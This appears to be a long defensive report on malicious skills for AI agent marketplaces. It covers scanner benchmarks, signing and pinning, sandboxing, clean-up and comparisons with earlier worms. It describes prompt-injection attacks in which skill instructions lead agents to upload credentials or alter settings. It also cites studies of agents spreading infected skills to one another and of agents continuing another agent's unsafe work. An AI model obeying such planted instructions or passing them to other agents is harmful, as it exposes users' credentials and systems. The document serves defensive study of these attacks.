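A scanner can miss a malicious skill or flag a benign one, so a test needs both kinds of skill. For MalSkillBench, Guo and colleagues assembled 3,944 malicious skills and 4,000 benign ones. Of the malicious skills, they generated 3,214 with a program, took 703 from real attacks, and took 27 from the test files of existing scanners. The benign skills were among the most downloaded on ClawHub.

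The team ran nine scanners built for skills, some of them in two modes. These are six of the twelve results:

| Scanner | Malicious skills caught | Honest skills wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Sentry Skill Scanner, with a language model | 98.4% | 23.4% |
| Cisco Skill Scanner, with a language model | 92.7% | 36.6% |
| Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard | 86.6% | 15.5% |
| Cisco Skill Scanner, fixed rules only | 35.6% | 9.6% |
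| Snyk Agent Scan | 28.7% | 2.1% |
| VirusTotal | 21.6% | 0.1% |

Scanners with a language model caught far more malicious skills because they could analyse the instructions and the code together. They also raised far more false alarms, since legitimate skills install programs, run commands and request access keys too. Whether these steps are harmful depends on the skill's task, and the models often misjudged whether the task required them.

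Attacks written purely as instructions were harder for most scanners to catch. AI-Infra-Guard caught 99.2% of the skills with harmful code but 74.8% of those with harmful instructions. Sentry's scanner caught 97.6% of the skills with harmful instructions in Guo and colleagues' detailed results, although they claim in their summary that the best scanner "collapses" on such attacks.

On the 703 skills from real attacks, VirusTotal's detection rate rose from 21.6% to 87.9%. Most of these skills delivered conventional malware, often through a false prerequisite, and two accounts had published 81% of them. VirusTotal caught 99.3% of the skills that delivered malware but only 3 of the 33 that stole credentials directly. The team also started its search from public reports, so antivirus companies had had time to learn about these attacks. The 87.9% rate is therefore a poor measure of protection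 against new kinds of attack, though it is a fair one for attacks like ClawHavoc.

VirusTotal's tiny false-alarm rate may also understate how often it flags benign skills. Those in the test set had already passed ClawHub's screening, which includes VirusTotal, so it was unlikely to flag many of them.

Adding older security tools didn't solve the problem. Guo and colleagues tried scanners for ordinary software packages and filters for prompt injection. One filter flagged every malicious skill, but it also flagged all 4,000 benign ones. When the team combined two tools and flagged a skill if either tool did, the false alarms from both added up. When they required both tools to agree, the combination either missed nearly all the attacks or still flagged most of the benign skills.

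### MalSkills and SkillLite

Two newer detectors try to work out how a skill's parts work together. *MALSKILLS* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a skill for troubleshooting remote connections. Its instructions have the agent prepare a diagnostic bundle, a settings file adds the user's cloud credentials to the bundle, and a script uploads it. Each file looks plausible alone. MalSkills lists the sensitive operations in all the files, traces the data that passes between them, and has a language model judge the whole chain.

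*SKILLLITE* (Ou, Deng and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model small enough to run locally, for people who don't want to send private skills to an outside company. Ordinary programs first collect suspicious passages from the skill. The model then identifies the skill's intended purpose and checks whether it justifies those passages.

| Detector | Test set | Malicious and honest skills | Caught | Wrongly flagged |
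|---|---|---|---|---|
| MalSkills | Skills from ClawHub | 100 and 100 | 92% | 5% |
| SkillLite | MalSkillBench | 3,944 and 4,000 | 86.9% | 5.1% |
| SkillLite | SkillTrustBench | 2,863 and 1,643 | 96.1% | 5.0% |
| SkillLite | Liu and colleagues' confirmed skills | 157 and 299 | 73.7% | 4.8% |

The last row is probably the best guide to SkillLite's performance on real attacks. However, one actor wrote 85 of the 157 malicious skills, so how SkillLite handles a single template could greatly change the result. The 96.1% is inflated because the team left out 1,014 skills that the test set labels "suspicious", which are likely the hardest to judge.

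A scanner's accuracy depends about as much on its language model as on its design. With a GPT-5.3 model, MalSkills caught 92% of malicious skills and wrongly flagged 5% of honest ones. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite it caught 95% but wrongly flagged 24%, and with DeepSeek-V3.2 it caught only 71%. Ou and colleagues ran most of the competing scanners on the same small model as SkillLite, so their comparison of designs is fair, but those scanners would probably do better with a stronger model. AI-Infra-Guard, for instance, wrongly flagged 23.0% of MalSkillBench's honest skills in their test and 15.5% in Guo and colleagues' test.

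Thorough scanning is slow. On MalSkillBench, AI-Infra-Guard took 97 seconds per skill and SkillLite took 27. At those speeds, one machine would need about 76 days to scan the 67,453 skills in ClawHub's dataset with AI-Infra-Guard, or 21 days with SkillLite. A registry can scan faster by paying for more machines, but it also has to scan every new version.

### Why most alarms can be false even with a good scanner

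Malicious skills make up between a third and nearly two thirds of the test sets, but closer to a few in a thousand skills on a large marketplace. A larger share of the same detector's alarms would therefore be false on the marketplace.

Suppose 200 of a marketplace's 100,000 skills (0.2%) are malicious, and its scanner catches 95% of malicious skills but wrongly flags 2% of honest ones. The scanner would flag 190 malicious skills and 1,996 honest ones, so a moderator who opens a flagged skill would have less than a 9% chance of finding a malicious one.

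In general, if *p* is the share of skills that are malicious, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, then

false alarms per true alarm = *f*(1 − *p*) / (*d* *p*)

Raising the detection rate *d* from 95% to 100% would barely reduce the number of false alarms the moderator gets for each true one, whereas halving the false-alarm rate *f* would halve that number. To get as many true alarms as false ones, the scanner would have to flag no more than about 0.19% of honest skills. If the Sentry scanner performed as it did on MalSkillBench, the same marketplace would get about 119 false alarms for each true one.

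Wang and colleagues got a much lower false-alarm rate when they ran MalSkills on 150,108 skills from seven registries. It flagged 620, of which the researchers confirmed 400 as malicious, leaving 220 false alarms. At the 5% false-alarm rate from their small test, there would have been about 7,500. The harmless skills in the small test were popular ones, which may do more things that look risky than the average skill. Such tests may therefore overstate the false-alarm rate for a whole marketplace. Nobody reviewed the 149,488 skills that MalSkills didn't flag, so its detection rate in the larger run is unknown.

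Of the 400 confirmed skills, 262 were previously unreported and came from ClawHub, skills.sh and Skills Directory, which all claim to screen skills. The marketplaces had not yet confirmed the findings when the team published.

Scanners can burden users with false alarms, as one small company found. In *Skills are the new npm install, so we scanned ours*, Alfred and Bob (2026) ran SkillSpector, without its language model, on 107 skills, plugins and sets of configuration files. They read all 276 findings that it rated high or critical and found nothing malicious. Seven findings described a real weakness or a deliberately broad setting, and the other 269 were mistakes. Some of the flagged files were security tools that quoted the attacks they were meant to block. The scanner also stopped nine of the ten malicious skills that the company planted as a test.

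A lightweight scanner can still flag skills for a second check. Koc and colleagues consider running a skill in a sandbox the most accurate method, but too resource-intensive to apply easily to an entire registry. Sandboxing only the flagged skills would take far fewer resources, but it would still miss code that stays dormant during the test, a problem Liu and colleagues also faced.

### Signatures and fixed versions

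When a user installs a skill, the agent can check that the files are the ones the marketplace examined. A digital signature shows who approved the files and that nobody has altered them since. ClawHub plans to add signing, but it is only a proposal in the pipeline that Koc and colleagues describe. A signature also doesn't make a file safe in every setting, since TrojanPony used a genuinely signed updater to load its malware.

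"Pinning" a version means recording a hash of its files, a short code that changes if anyone edits them. The agent refuses or reports any version whose hash doesn't match. Red Hat (2026) warns that without this check, a user who reinstalls a Claude Code plug-in gets whatever is in the source repository at that moment, including a harmful change made an hour earlier.

In September 2026, AIR disclosed a flaw in how four coding agents checked fixed versions. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) reports that Anthropic has patched Claude Code and OpenAI has patched Codex, but that GitHub Copilot had no patch at the time of disclosure and Google retired Gemini CLI instead of repairing it.

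Alfred and Bob (2026), in *We pinned every AI skill we run to a hash*, tested pinning their company's 60 skills, plugins and local packages to hashes. A daily check taking about six seconds handled all ten planted test cases correctly, including a single line added to a skill's instructions. The test was small and the people who built the check chose the cases, but detecting a changed file is much easier than recognising a malicious one.

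The company also waits 14 days before it trusts a changed skill, to give others time to discover an attack. That would have been too short for the Paperclip clones. Their author altered the skills on July 11, and Zenity noticed 21 days later, on August 1. A longer wait would catch more attacks but would also delay security fixes.

Pinning can't protect someone whose first copy was already malicious. It also doesn't cover anything the agent fetches from outside the package, which is how the publisher of *money-radar* could change its recommendations and AIR could change its test skill after the review.

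### Curated collections

In a curated collection, someone approves each skill before others can install it. A company can do this for its own staff, and some vendors do it for their customers. According to Novaknown's *Anthropic Sold Small Teams Claude Add-ons and Kept the Malware Check* (2026), Anthropic opened a marketplace of add-ons to companies on its Team plan in February, but the malware scanning it introduced in August covers only the Enterprise plan, which requires at least 20 seats. Other customers have to read the code themselves.

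Curation is only as effective as the review behind it, and the maintainers who accepted AIR's test skill could not review content that AIR had not yet written.

### Isolation, approval and restricted tokens while a skill runs

Defences at this stage limit the damage any skill can do, even if it hasn't been recognised as malicious. VirusTotal recommends running skills in a sandbox with as few rights as possible, allowing connections only to approved addresses, and logging every outgoing request and tool call. It also recommends short-lived tokens that each work for only one task. VirusTotal gives no measurements of how many attacks these steps would stop, so the middle columns below are inferences from how the attacks worked.

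| Defence | An attack it would hinder | An attack it would miss | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation from the user's files | The Paperclip infostealer, which searched the computer for passwords | *money-radar*, which needed no files | Recommended |
| Connections only to approved addresses | The table skill that uploads its user's data | Theft through a service the user has approved | Recommended |
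| Approval before sensitive actions | *letssendit*, if the user saw and refused the payment | ClawHavoc, whose victims typed in their own passwords | Recommended |
| Short-lived tokens for one task | Later use of a stolen token | Misuse during the task itself | Recommended |
| A written rule prohibiting the action | Uploads disguised as backups | Attacks on models that ignore the rule | Measured by Schmotz and colleagues |

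The only measured defence in the table is also the easiest to add, but it relies on the model and helped GPT-5.2 far more than Gemini 3 Pro. A sandbox or a blocked connection works even if the model has been fooled.

Isolation makes skills less convenient to use. OpenClaw's standard sandbox has no network connection, so the *Weather* skill couldn't fetch a forecast from inside it unless the user granted access, ideally to only the two forecast services. That is easy for a weather skill, but a research skill may need to open thousands of sites, and a list that allows them all offers little protection. Attackers can also use services that people already allow. The TrojanPony attacker collected stolen secrets in a Telegram chat, and Telegram is one of the apps people use to control OpenClaw.

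Approval prompts interrupt the user, who may stop reading them. They work best for rare actions with an obvious meaning, such as sending money. Most people can tell very little about what a script will do from a request to run it.

In the earlier example, each of the ten skills could use all five credentials. Restricted tokens would limit that access. A separate program, called a broker, would hold the credentials and issue a token for one task at a time. If the user asked to check today's appointments, the broker would issue a token that can only read the calendar and expires after ten minutes. A malicious skill active during that task could still copy the appointments, but it couldn't send mail, reach the cloud account or use the token the next day.

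The broker has to be outside the agent's reach, or a script running under the user's account could read the original credentials. It also has to determine what access each task requires. If it relies on the agent for this, a malicious skill can have the agent request more than the task needs. Each outside service also has to offer tokens this narrow.

VirusTotal's blog also describes two experimental plugins that check files while an agent works. Both use VirusTotal's service but are community projects, not official releases. One watches the folders an OpenClaw agent uses and can quarantine known malware. The other, for Hermes Agent, adds VirusTotal's verdict to what the model reads. By default, the Hermes plugin lets the agent continue if VirusTotal is unreachable. Even its strict setting blocks only files that VirusTotal has already identified as malicious, so a new attack written in plain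 English would get through.

### Cleaning up after a malicious skill

When ClawHub finds a malicious skill, it can hide or revoke the listing, ban the publisher and cancel the publisher's access tokens. It can also hold back the account's later uploads until someone reviews them. These steps protect people who haven't installed the skill yet. OpenClaw offers an appeal in case a ban is mistaken.

With remote disabling, the marketplace would send agents a list of banned skills, and each agent would stop loading any that it had installed. OpenClaw's description of its moderation doesn't mention such a feature. Remote disabling would work quickly, but it would give the marketplace power over software on people's computers, and an attacker who gained control of the feature could disable legitimate skills. It also wouldn't undo changes that a skill had already made elsewhere.

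Some of those changes are outside the skill's folder. A skill called *evilweather* displayed a real forecast and then tried to add the attacker's key to the list of keys the machine accepts for login. If the key is added and the machine accepts such logins from outside, the attacker can log in without the agent. Guo and colleagues found another skill, *project-init*, that changed Claude Code's settings so that every new session fetched and ran the attacker's code.

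Someone who has run a malicious skill therefore needs to do more than delete it:

1. Stop the agent and disconnect the computer, so that nothing more leaves it.
2. Remove the skill, then inspect the startup files, the check-in list, scheduled jobs, the agent's settings and the list of login keys.
3. Replace every credential the agent could reach, using a different computer, and end all logged-in sessions.

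The order matters because an infostealer still running could collect the new passwords too. If the skill installed a trojan, reinstalling the operating system is safer than searching for every change it made. The third step may take an hour for five credentials, but it would take a company much longer if its agent could reach hundreds, which is another reason to restrict access beforehand.

Inspection is easier with a clean copy for comparison. VirusTotal advises people to make startup files read-only by default, monitor them for changes and review each edit as they would code. This advice conflicts with how OpenClaw uses some of the files, because the agent is supposed to add its own notes to them. Keeping the notes in a separate file would let the user lock the rest.

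Users can't take these steps unless someone tells them they need to. OpenClaw says it publicly discloses flaws in the ClawHub service when users need to replace credentials or take other action, but a notice on a website may not reach someone who installed a skill months ago.

### Open and curated marketplaces

The first argument for open marketplaces is that very few skills are malicious. Anyone can publish a tool for an unusual task without persuading a reviewer that it matters, and outsiders can examine the whole collection, which is how independent researchers found many of the attacks. OpenClaw has made this work easier by publishing its scan results. In July it also released *ClawScan* (2026), a program that lets anyone run several scanners on a skill and compare the scanners on standard tests.

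Supporters of curation can point to the same low share of malicious skills. When attacks are this rare, automated scanners either miss many of them or raise so many false alarms that the attacks are hard to find, and someone has to read the doubtful cases. An open marketplace produces too many of these cases for people to review. OpenClaw scans thousands of submissions a day. Spending ten minutes on each of 2,000 submissions would take 333 hours, which would require about 42 reviewers working eight-hour days. At the same pace, one reviewer could check 20 daily updates to a curated collection of 500 skills in less than half a day.

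Reviewers who curate skills can be fooled, as AIR's test showed, and their approval makes people less careful. Small collections leave out useful skills, which may send users back to GitHub, where nobody checks them. A collection's operator can also favour its own products or reserve the best protection for its largest customers.

The choice between a small collection of skills with fixed versions and a large marketplace depends mostly on what the agent can access. If it has payment details or a company's credentials, the small collection seems worth the loss of choice, provided that someone also reviews the updates. If the agent runs in a sandbox and holds no valuable credentials, its user has much less to lose from a bad skill and more to gain from a marketplace with tens of thousands of skills.

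## How this spread differs from classic malware

Signatures, fixed versions and antivirus scans all come from earlier efforts to stop malicious software. How well they work against malicious skills depends partly on how much those skills differ from earlier malware. Four older cases are useful for comparison: the Morris worm, the Melissa macro virus, malicious browser extensions, and Shai-Hulud, a worm that spreads through JavaScript packages.

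### From the Morris worm to browser extensions

On November 2, 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm that broke into Unix computers over the early internet. It exploited flaws in two common network programs, guessed passwords, and used logins that some machines accepted from one another without a password. From each infected computer, it looked for others and copied itself to them, so nobody had to open or install anything. By a common estimate, it infected about 6,000 computers, a tenth of the internet at the time. Restarting a computer removed the worm, but other machines could reinfect it until administrators repaired the flaws.

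Melissa, which appeared in March 1999, was a macro, a small program stored inside a Word document. When someone opened the document and let the macro run, it emailed the document to the first 50 addresses in their address book. It didn't need to exploit a software flaw, because Microsoft had designed macros to be able to send email. Melissa also copied itself into the template that Word loads at startup, much as a malicious skill can write to an agent's startup files. In 2022 Microsoft began blocking macros by default in files from the internet.

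A browser extension adds features to a browser and can often read the pages its user visits. In December 2024 an attacker tricked an employee of the security company Cyberhaven into granting access to the company's extension account, then published a malicious update. The extension had about 400,000 users, and browsers install such updates automatically. The update stole login sessions but didn't copy itself to other extensions. Skills mostly lack two controls that apply to extensions. Browsers enforce the permissions an extension declares, and browser makers can disable a malicious extension on users' computers.

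### Shai-Hulud

npm is the main public registry for JavaScript packages, which programmers use to avoid writing common functions themselves. CISA's *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025), an alert from the US government's cybersecurity agency, describes a worm that had compromised more than 500 of these packages. It spreads in a loop:

1. A developer installs an infected package, and the worm runs on the developer's computer.
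2. It searches for credentials, sends them to the attacker and also posts them in a public GitHub repository.
3. It logs in to npm as the developer, adds itself to the developer's other packages and publishes new versions.
4. Other developers install those versions.

Attackers have reused this method so often that Trent (2026) calls it ordinary in *Self-Propagating Supply-Chain Worms Are Now Routine*. The largest recent case is ChainDrop. It began on August 4, 2026, when an attacker took over the GitHub account of the developer behind *keyv*, a popular package for storing data. According to the security company Cycode, the attacker changed the package's code at 09:02 and an infected version reached npm at 09:35. By 10:28, infected versions of several related packages had followed. Elastic Security Labs found that the worm used stolen npm credentials to infect every other package the developer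 could publish.

ChainDrop exploited no flaw in npm. *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the worm's first infected releases had valid certificates of origin because they came from the project's real publishing process. Like the install figures for skills, the two billion in that title is not a count of victims. The number of infected packages is also uncertain. According to The Hacker News' *Keyv-Linked npm Worm Poisons Hundreds of Packages* (2026), the security company SafeDep verified 79, while another, Aikido, reported at least 868.

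These worms now also target coding agents. A wave in May 2026 added hooks (commands that run automatically when a session starts) to Claude Code's settings. The hooks remain after the developer deletes the infected package, according to the security blog Hive Security. By September, Shai-Hulud was searching 469 places for credentials, including the settings of AI tools (The Hacker News, *Shai-Hulud's Reach Just Grew to 469 Credential Locations. Here's What That Means*, 2026).

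### The cases side by side

| | Morris worm | Melissa | Malicious browser extension | Shai-Hulud | Malicious skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What carries the attack | A program | A macro in a document | Extension code | Code in a package | Instructions, scripts or both |
| Software flaw needed | Usually, though it also guessed passwords | No | No | No | No |
| Who decides to install it | Nobody | The person who opens the document | The user, though updates are automatic | A developer or an automated build | The user or the agent |
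| Access at the start | The attacked program's or user's account | The user's account | The permissions the user granted | The account that installs the package | Whatever the agent can use |
| How it copies itself | Breaks into other computers | Emails itself to 50 addresses | Usually doesn't | Publishes infected packages as the victim | Usually doesn't; in experiments, the agent recommends it |
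| What remains after removal | Nothing after a restart, but reinfection is possible | Infected documents | Stolen sessions | Stolen credentials, and hooks in later versions | Stolen credentials, changed startup files, scheduled jobs |
| What a fix looks like | Repair the flaws and choose better passwords | Block macros and clean documents | Disable the extension and end sessions | Remove the packages, clean or rebuild machines, replace credentials | Remove the skill, inspect the agent's files, replace credentials |

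Most entries in the last column have a precedent in an earlier column. The clearest exceptions are in the first row, where the attack can consist of instructions alone, and the third, where a program can decide to install the skill.

### Which differences are real

Harmful instructions in plain language existed before AI agents. In 2002 a hoax email circulated among Windows users with the false claim that *jdbgmgr.exe*, a legitimate file on their computers, was a virus, and with instructions to delete it and warn everyone they knew. The email contained no code, so it did damage and spread only when readers believed it and followed the instructions by hand. Any of them could ask a friend first. An agent can read such a message and carry it out within seconds, using tools that can affect far more than one file.

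This difference makes skills harder to scan. A macro or an npm script is code, which a scanner can separate from the document or description around it. With a skill, the scanner has to judge whether an ordinary sentence serves the user, and that sentence may be outside the package. A survey by AIR, cited by Li and colleagues, found that 17,822 of 142,836 published skills (12.5%) referred the agent to outside sources of instructions that it had no good reason to trust, though most of those skills are probably honest.

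The agent's role in installation also sets malicious skills apart from Melissa, which needed a person to open a document. The difference from npm is smaller today, because agents install packages too. *How AI coding tools could amplify software supply-chain attacks* (Adebayo, 2026) reports figures from the company Bloom Security, which found that agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical company computer and that the number can approach 350 on developers' machines. Bloom sells protection against this risk, and its customers may use agents more than most companies do. Still, an agent that chooses software for its user can choose a bad package as easily as a bad skill, and even before agents, installing one npm package could bring in dozens of others that nobody had chosen individually. A skill also lets its author address the agent directly, both in the description that helps the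 agent choose and in the instructions that follow.

Access granted in advance is a weaker reason to consider malicious skills new. npm packages don't normally run in isolation, although Snyk (2026) contrasts skills with "traditional packages that execute in isolated contexts". An npm installation script runs with the rights of whoever installs the package, which is why Shai-Hulud can read a developer's credentials. On a computer with an agent, it could read the agent's credentials too. A skill's advantage is that it can direct the agent's existing tools, so it doesn't need a separate program for every service it abuses.

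Skills differ much more sharply from browser extensions and the old ChatGPT plugins. Li and colleagues rate plugins as well protected and skills as exposed on three points: keeping instructions apart from data, making declared limits binding, and restricting how long one approval lasts. Skills therefore lack protections that some earlier extensions had, though npm packages never had most of them either.

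Changes in wording matter even less for skills, because their files don't change as they spread. Around 1990, virus writers were already producing viruses that altered their own code to avoid detection, but they designed each copy to keep working. When a language model rewords an instruction, nobody has designed the new version to work. *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), the latest version of the ClawWorm paper, reports that instructions copied through chat messages infected the next agent 74% of the time, compared with 96% for a recommended skill. Rewording could in principle produce a more persuasive version that spreads further, but in this experiment it mostly weakened the attack. It also makes exact-match detection harder, which helps the attacker only if the new wording still works.

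### The case for continuity

Criminals have so far made little use of what is new about agent skills. ClawHavoc and TrojanPony delivered ordinary infostealers through lookalike names, false prerequisites and tampered copies, all of which were in use before agents existed. Li and colleagues also describe a demonstration from December 2025 in which the security team Cato CTRL disguised ransomware as a skill for making GIF images. Apart from the agent's involvement, this was a type of trojan that has existed for decades. The script downloaded a known program, MedusaLocker, and encrypted the user's files while the agent received normal-looking output.

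All the malicious skills Snyk confirmed contained malicious code, and 91% also contained prompt injection, a combination Snyk considers new. The 91% may include skills that don't try to manipulate the model, because Snyk's definition of prompt injection covers disguised commands. In Snyk's published example, the scanner flagged an encoded download command in a false prerequisite as prompt injection. Such a command can also fool a person, without manipulating the model. Liu and colleagues counted attempts to override the agent's instructions separately and found them in 24 of their 157 confirmed malicious skills, or 15%.

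None of the seven incidents that Li and colleagues examined involved agents passing a malicious skill to one another, whereas conventional worms have replicated themselves on npm several times. Katie Paxton-Fear, a security specialist at Semgrep, told Muncaster that ChainDrop's methods were nothing new after Shai-Hulud. Scanners have trouble with known attacks on npm too. *Is Shai-Hulud back?* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that in September Aikido found four new npm releases containing a payload it had already documented.

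Shai-Hulud also shows that a skill worm wouldn't need agents to recommend it to each other. With a stolen publishing token, malware can add itself to software that people already use and trust, and reach them when they update. The attacker behind TrojanPony did something similar by hand with 20 of one developer's projects. An automated version for skills would probably be easier to build than a reliable chain of recommendations, because every recommendation has to work on another model.

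The continuity argument therefore better describes the attacks seen so far, but it is a poor guide to defence because *money-radar* and *letssendit* needed no malware. Whether agents could sustain an outbreak by recommending skills is a separate question, which calculation can partly answer.

### The epidemic threshold

Suppose each infected agent exposes *c* agents that are not yet infected, over the whole time it remains infected. If each of those becomes infected with probability *p*, one infected agent produces on average

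*R* = *c* × *p*

new infections. If *R* is above 1, the number of infections tends to grow. If it is below 1, the outbreak dies out.

ClawWorm's skill route had a success rate of *p* = 0.81 over four models. At that rate, an infected agent has to expose more than 1 / 0.81, or about 1.23, others for the outbreak to grow. At *p* = 0.01, it has to expose more than 100. If each infected agent exposes five others (*c* = 5) and *p* is 0.81, it infects about four of them on average, and the fifth round alone would add about 1,090 agents if enough uninfected ones remain. With the same *c* and *p* = 0.1, each infected agent infects only 0.5 others on average (*R* = 0.5), and the average outbreak reaches 1 / (1 − 0.5) = 2 agents, including the first.

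The same calculation helps explain Melissa. The virus mailed itself to 50 addresses, so it could grow even if most people were careful, as long as more than one recipient in 50 opened the document and allowed the macro. In practice the threshold was somewhat higher, because colleagues share many contacts and some of the 50 recipients were already infected.

Zhang and colleagues apply the idea to 40,000 OpenClaw agents. They assume that each infected agent meets five others in every round of contact and use the 84% success rate for MiniMax-M2.5, which gives 5 × 0.84 = 4.2 new infections per infected agent per round. Under these assumptions, infection approaches its maximum within seven or eight rounds.

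The five contacts are an assumption, although the researchers call it conservative. Their model also assumes that any agent can meet any other. In a group chat with six agents, the first infected agent can infect the other five, but the attack can then continue only if one of the six belongs to another group or a new agent joins. A network of many small, separate groups may therefore stop a worm that could reach nearly every agent in the model.

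### Why a laboratory success rate is not *p*

ClawWorm's 81% success rate applies only after the skill is installed. On a live network, an agent must first notice a recommendation and then decide to install the skill. Nobody has measured how often either happens, so the first two percentages in this example are invented. If 20% of exposed agents read the post, 5% of those install the skill, and the worm then succeeds 81% of the time, *p* is 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.81 = 0.0081. Each infected agent would have to expose more than 123 others for the worm to keep spreading.

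The way an instruction arrives also changes *p*. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in 20 scenarios. The agents did something prohibited in 0% to 5% of ordinary tasks, depending on the model. When the researchers gave them another agent's unfinished, unsafe work and told them to continue it, the rate rose to 40% to 95%. That was 5 to 45 percentage points higher than when the researchers asked for the same harmful act directly. A model that refuses a suspicious request may therefore accept the same plan when it looks like work in progress. The researchers supplied the unsafe work themselves, so the test measures how agents respond to such work, not how often they would encounter it.

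*Share-Borne AI Virus* reports a simulation in which AI assistants could not message each other, but their simulated users exchanged documents. An infected assistant kept the attacker's instructions in its memory and put them into documents it wrote later, with help from an outside service run by the attacker. When an uninfected assistant opened a document, that document was infected 18% to 55% of the time, depending on the model. Assistants that opened an infected document adopted the attacker's goal in 69% to 100% of cases.

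In larger simulations with 30 assistants, those infected early infected 1.3 to 2.1 others on average, above the threshold of 1. Yet infections grew at a fairly steady pace, about one new assistant every two time steps, because infected documents reached new readers slowly. More than half of the infected assistants infected no others, partly because uninfected ones ran out, while the most active fifth caused 69% of the transmissions. An outbreak may therefore fail if it starts with a poorly connected agent, even where *R* is above 1. These assistants had to read whatever their users gave them, so the results don't show how many would accept a stranger's skill.

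### How shared models, check-ins and removal change the result

An average value of *p* can be misleading when agents run on different models. Suppose each infected agent exposes three others, half the agents run on a model with *p* = 0.4, and the other half never obey. If the two groups mix evenly, *R* is 3 × 0.2 = 0.6 and the attack dies out. If agents mostly meet others on the same model, as they might within one company, *R* in the vulnerable group approaches 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 and the attack can grow there.

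When many agents share a model, it is also worthwhile for an attacker to tailor the text to that model. *Share-Borne AI Virus* describes tuning an attack separately for each model and reports that it took 4,002 test jobs to get one that spread reliably with GPT-5.6 Luna. Work on Grok 4.6 stopped after 571 jobs because of the cost. Once tuned, the same text may work on every agent that uses the model. However, a single update that trains the model to refuse would lower *p* for all of those agents at once.

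Scheduled check-ins continue around the clock, which raises *c* and can expose the same agent repeatedly. If an agent had an independent 1% chance of infection at each of 48 half-hourly check-ins, its chance of infection over a day would be 1 − 0.99^48, or about 38%. The real figure would probably be lower, because a model that ignores a post once will often ignore it again, and a post may disappear from the feed before the next check-in. Frequent check-ins also shorten the time between infections, so an attack can reach more agents before anyone notices.

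Even the people who run the agents have trouble counting contacts. Wu and colleagues started two supposedly separate coding environments with a common program's default settings and passed data from one to the other over a shared network. They supplied the address themselves, so the test doesn't show that agents would find the connection. But an estimate of *c* based only on the visible chat channels would have missed this connection.

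Removal lowers *c* by giving each infected agent less time to expose others. In Zhang and colleagues' model, if an infected agent meets *k* new agents per round and clean-up then removes a share *g* of all infections, the attack grows at first only if

(1 + *kp*)(1 − *g*) > 1

Clean-up alone can contain the worm if it removes enough infections per round, according to the researchers' own formula. They concluded otherwise after trying clean-up rates of 5% and 50%. With five contacts and their average success rate of 63%, the attack shrinks once clean-up removes more than 76% of infections per round. With one contact, 50% is enough. Reaching 76% would be difficult if each agent's owner had to discover the infection, but a marketplace that removes the skill can cut off many new infections at once.

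How much this helps depends on speed and the number of copies. ChainDrop reached several packages in less than 90 minutes, while the Paperclip clones stayed on skills.sh for about three weeks. Li and colleagues note that the Paperclip attacker had put the same installation file in seven places, so removing one left the others available. They also note that the skill format has no way to recall installed copies. In one run of the document simulation, a single file kept infecting new readers for 41 time steps. Clearing an assistant's memory would not have stopped it from opening the file again.

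Some defences lower *p* instead. When Zhang and colleagues added the strictest rules they could find in public OpenClaw templates to the agents' startup files, the skill route's success fell from 81% to 50%. Each infected agent must then expose 2 others, rather than 1.23, to keep the worm spreading, which is an improvement but still a low threshold. Turning on OpenClaw's sandbox reduced success to zero, because the agent could no longer change its real startup files. Restricting which commands an agent could run could look effective because it stopped all the harmful tasks in the test, but agents still passed the worm on in 70% of trials, compared with 76% without the restriction.
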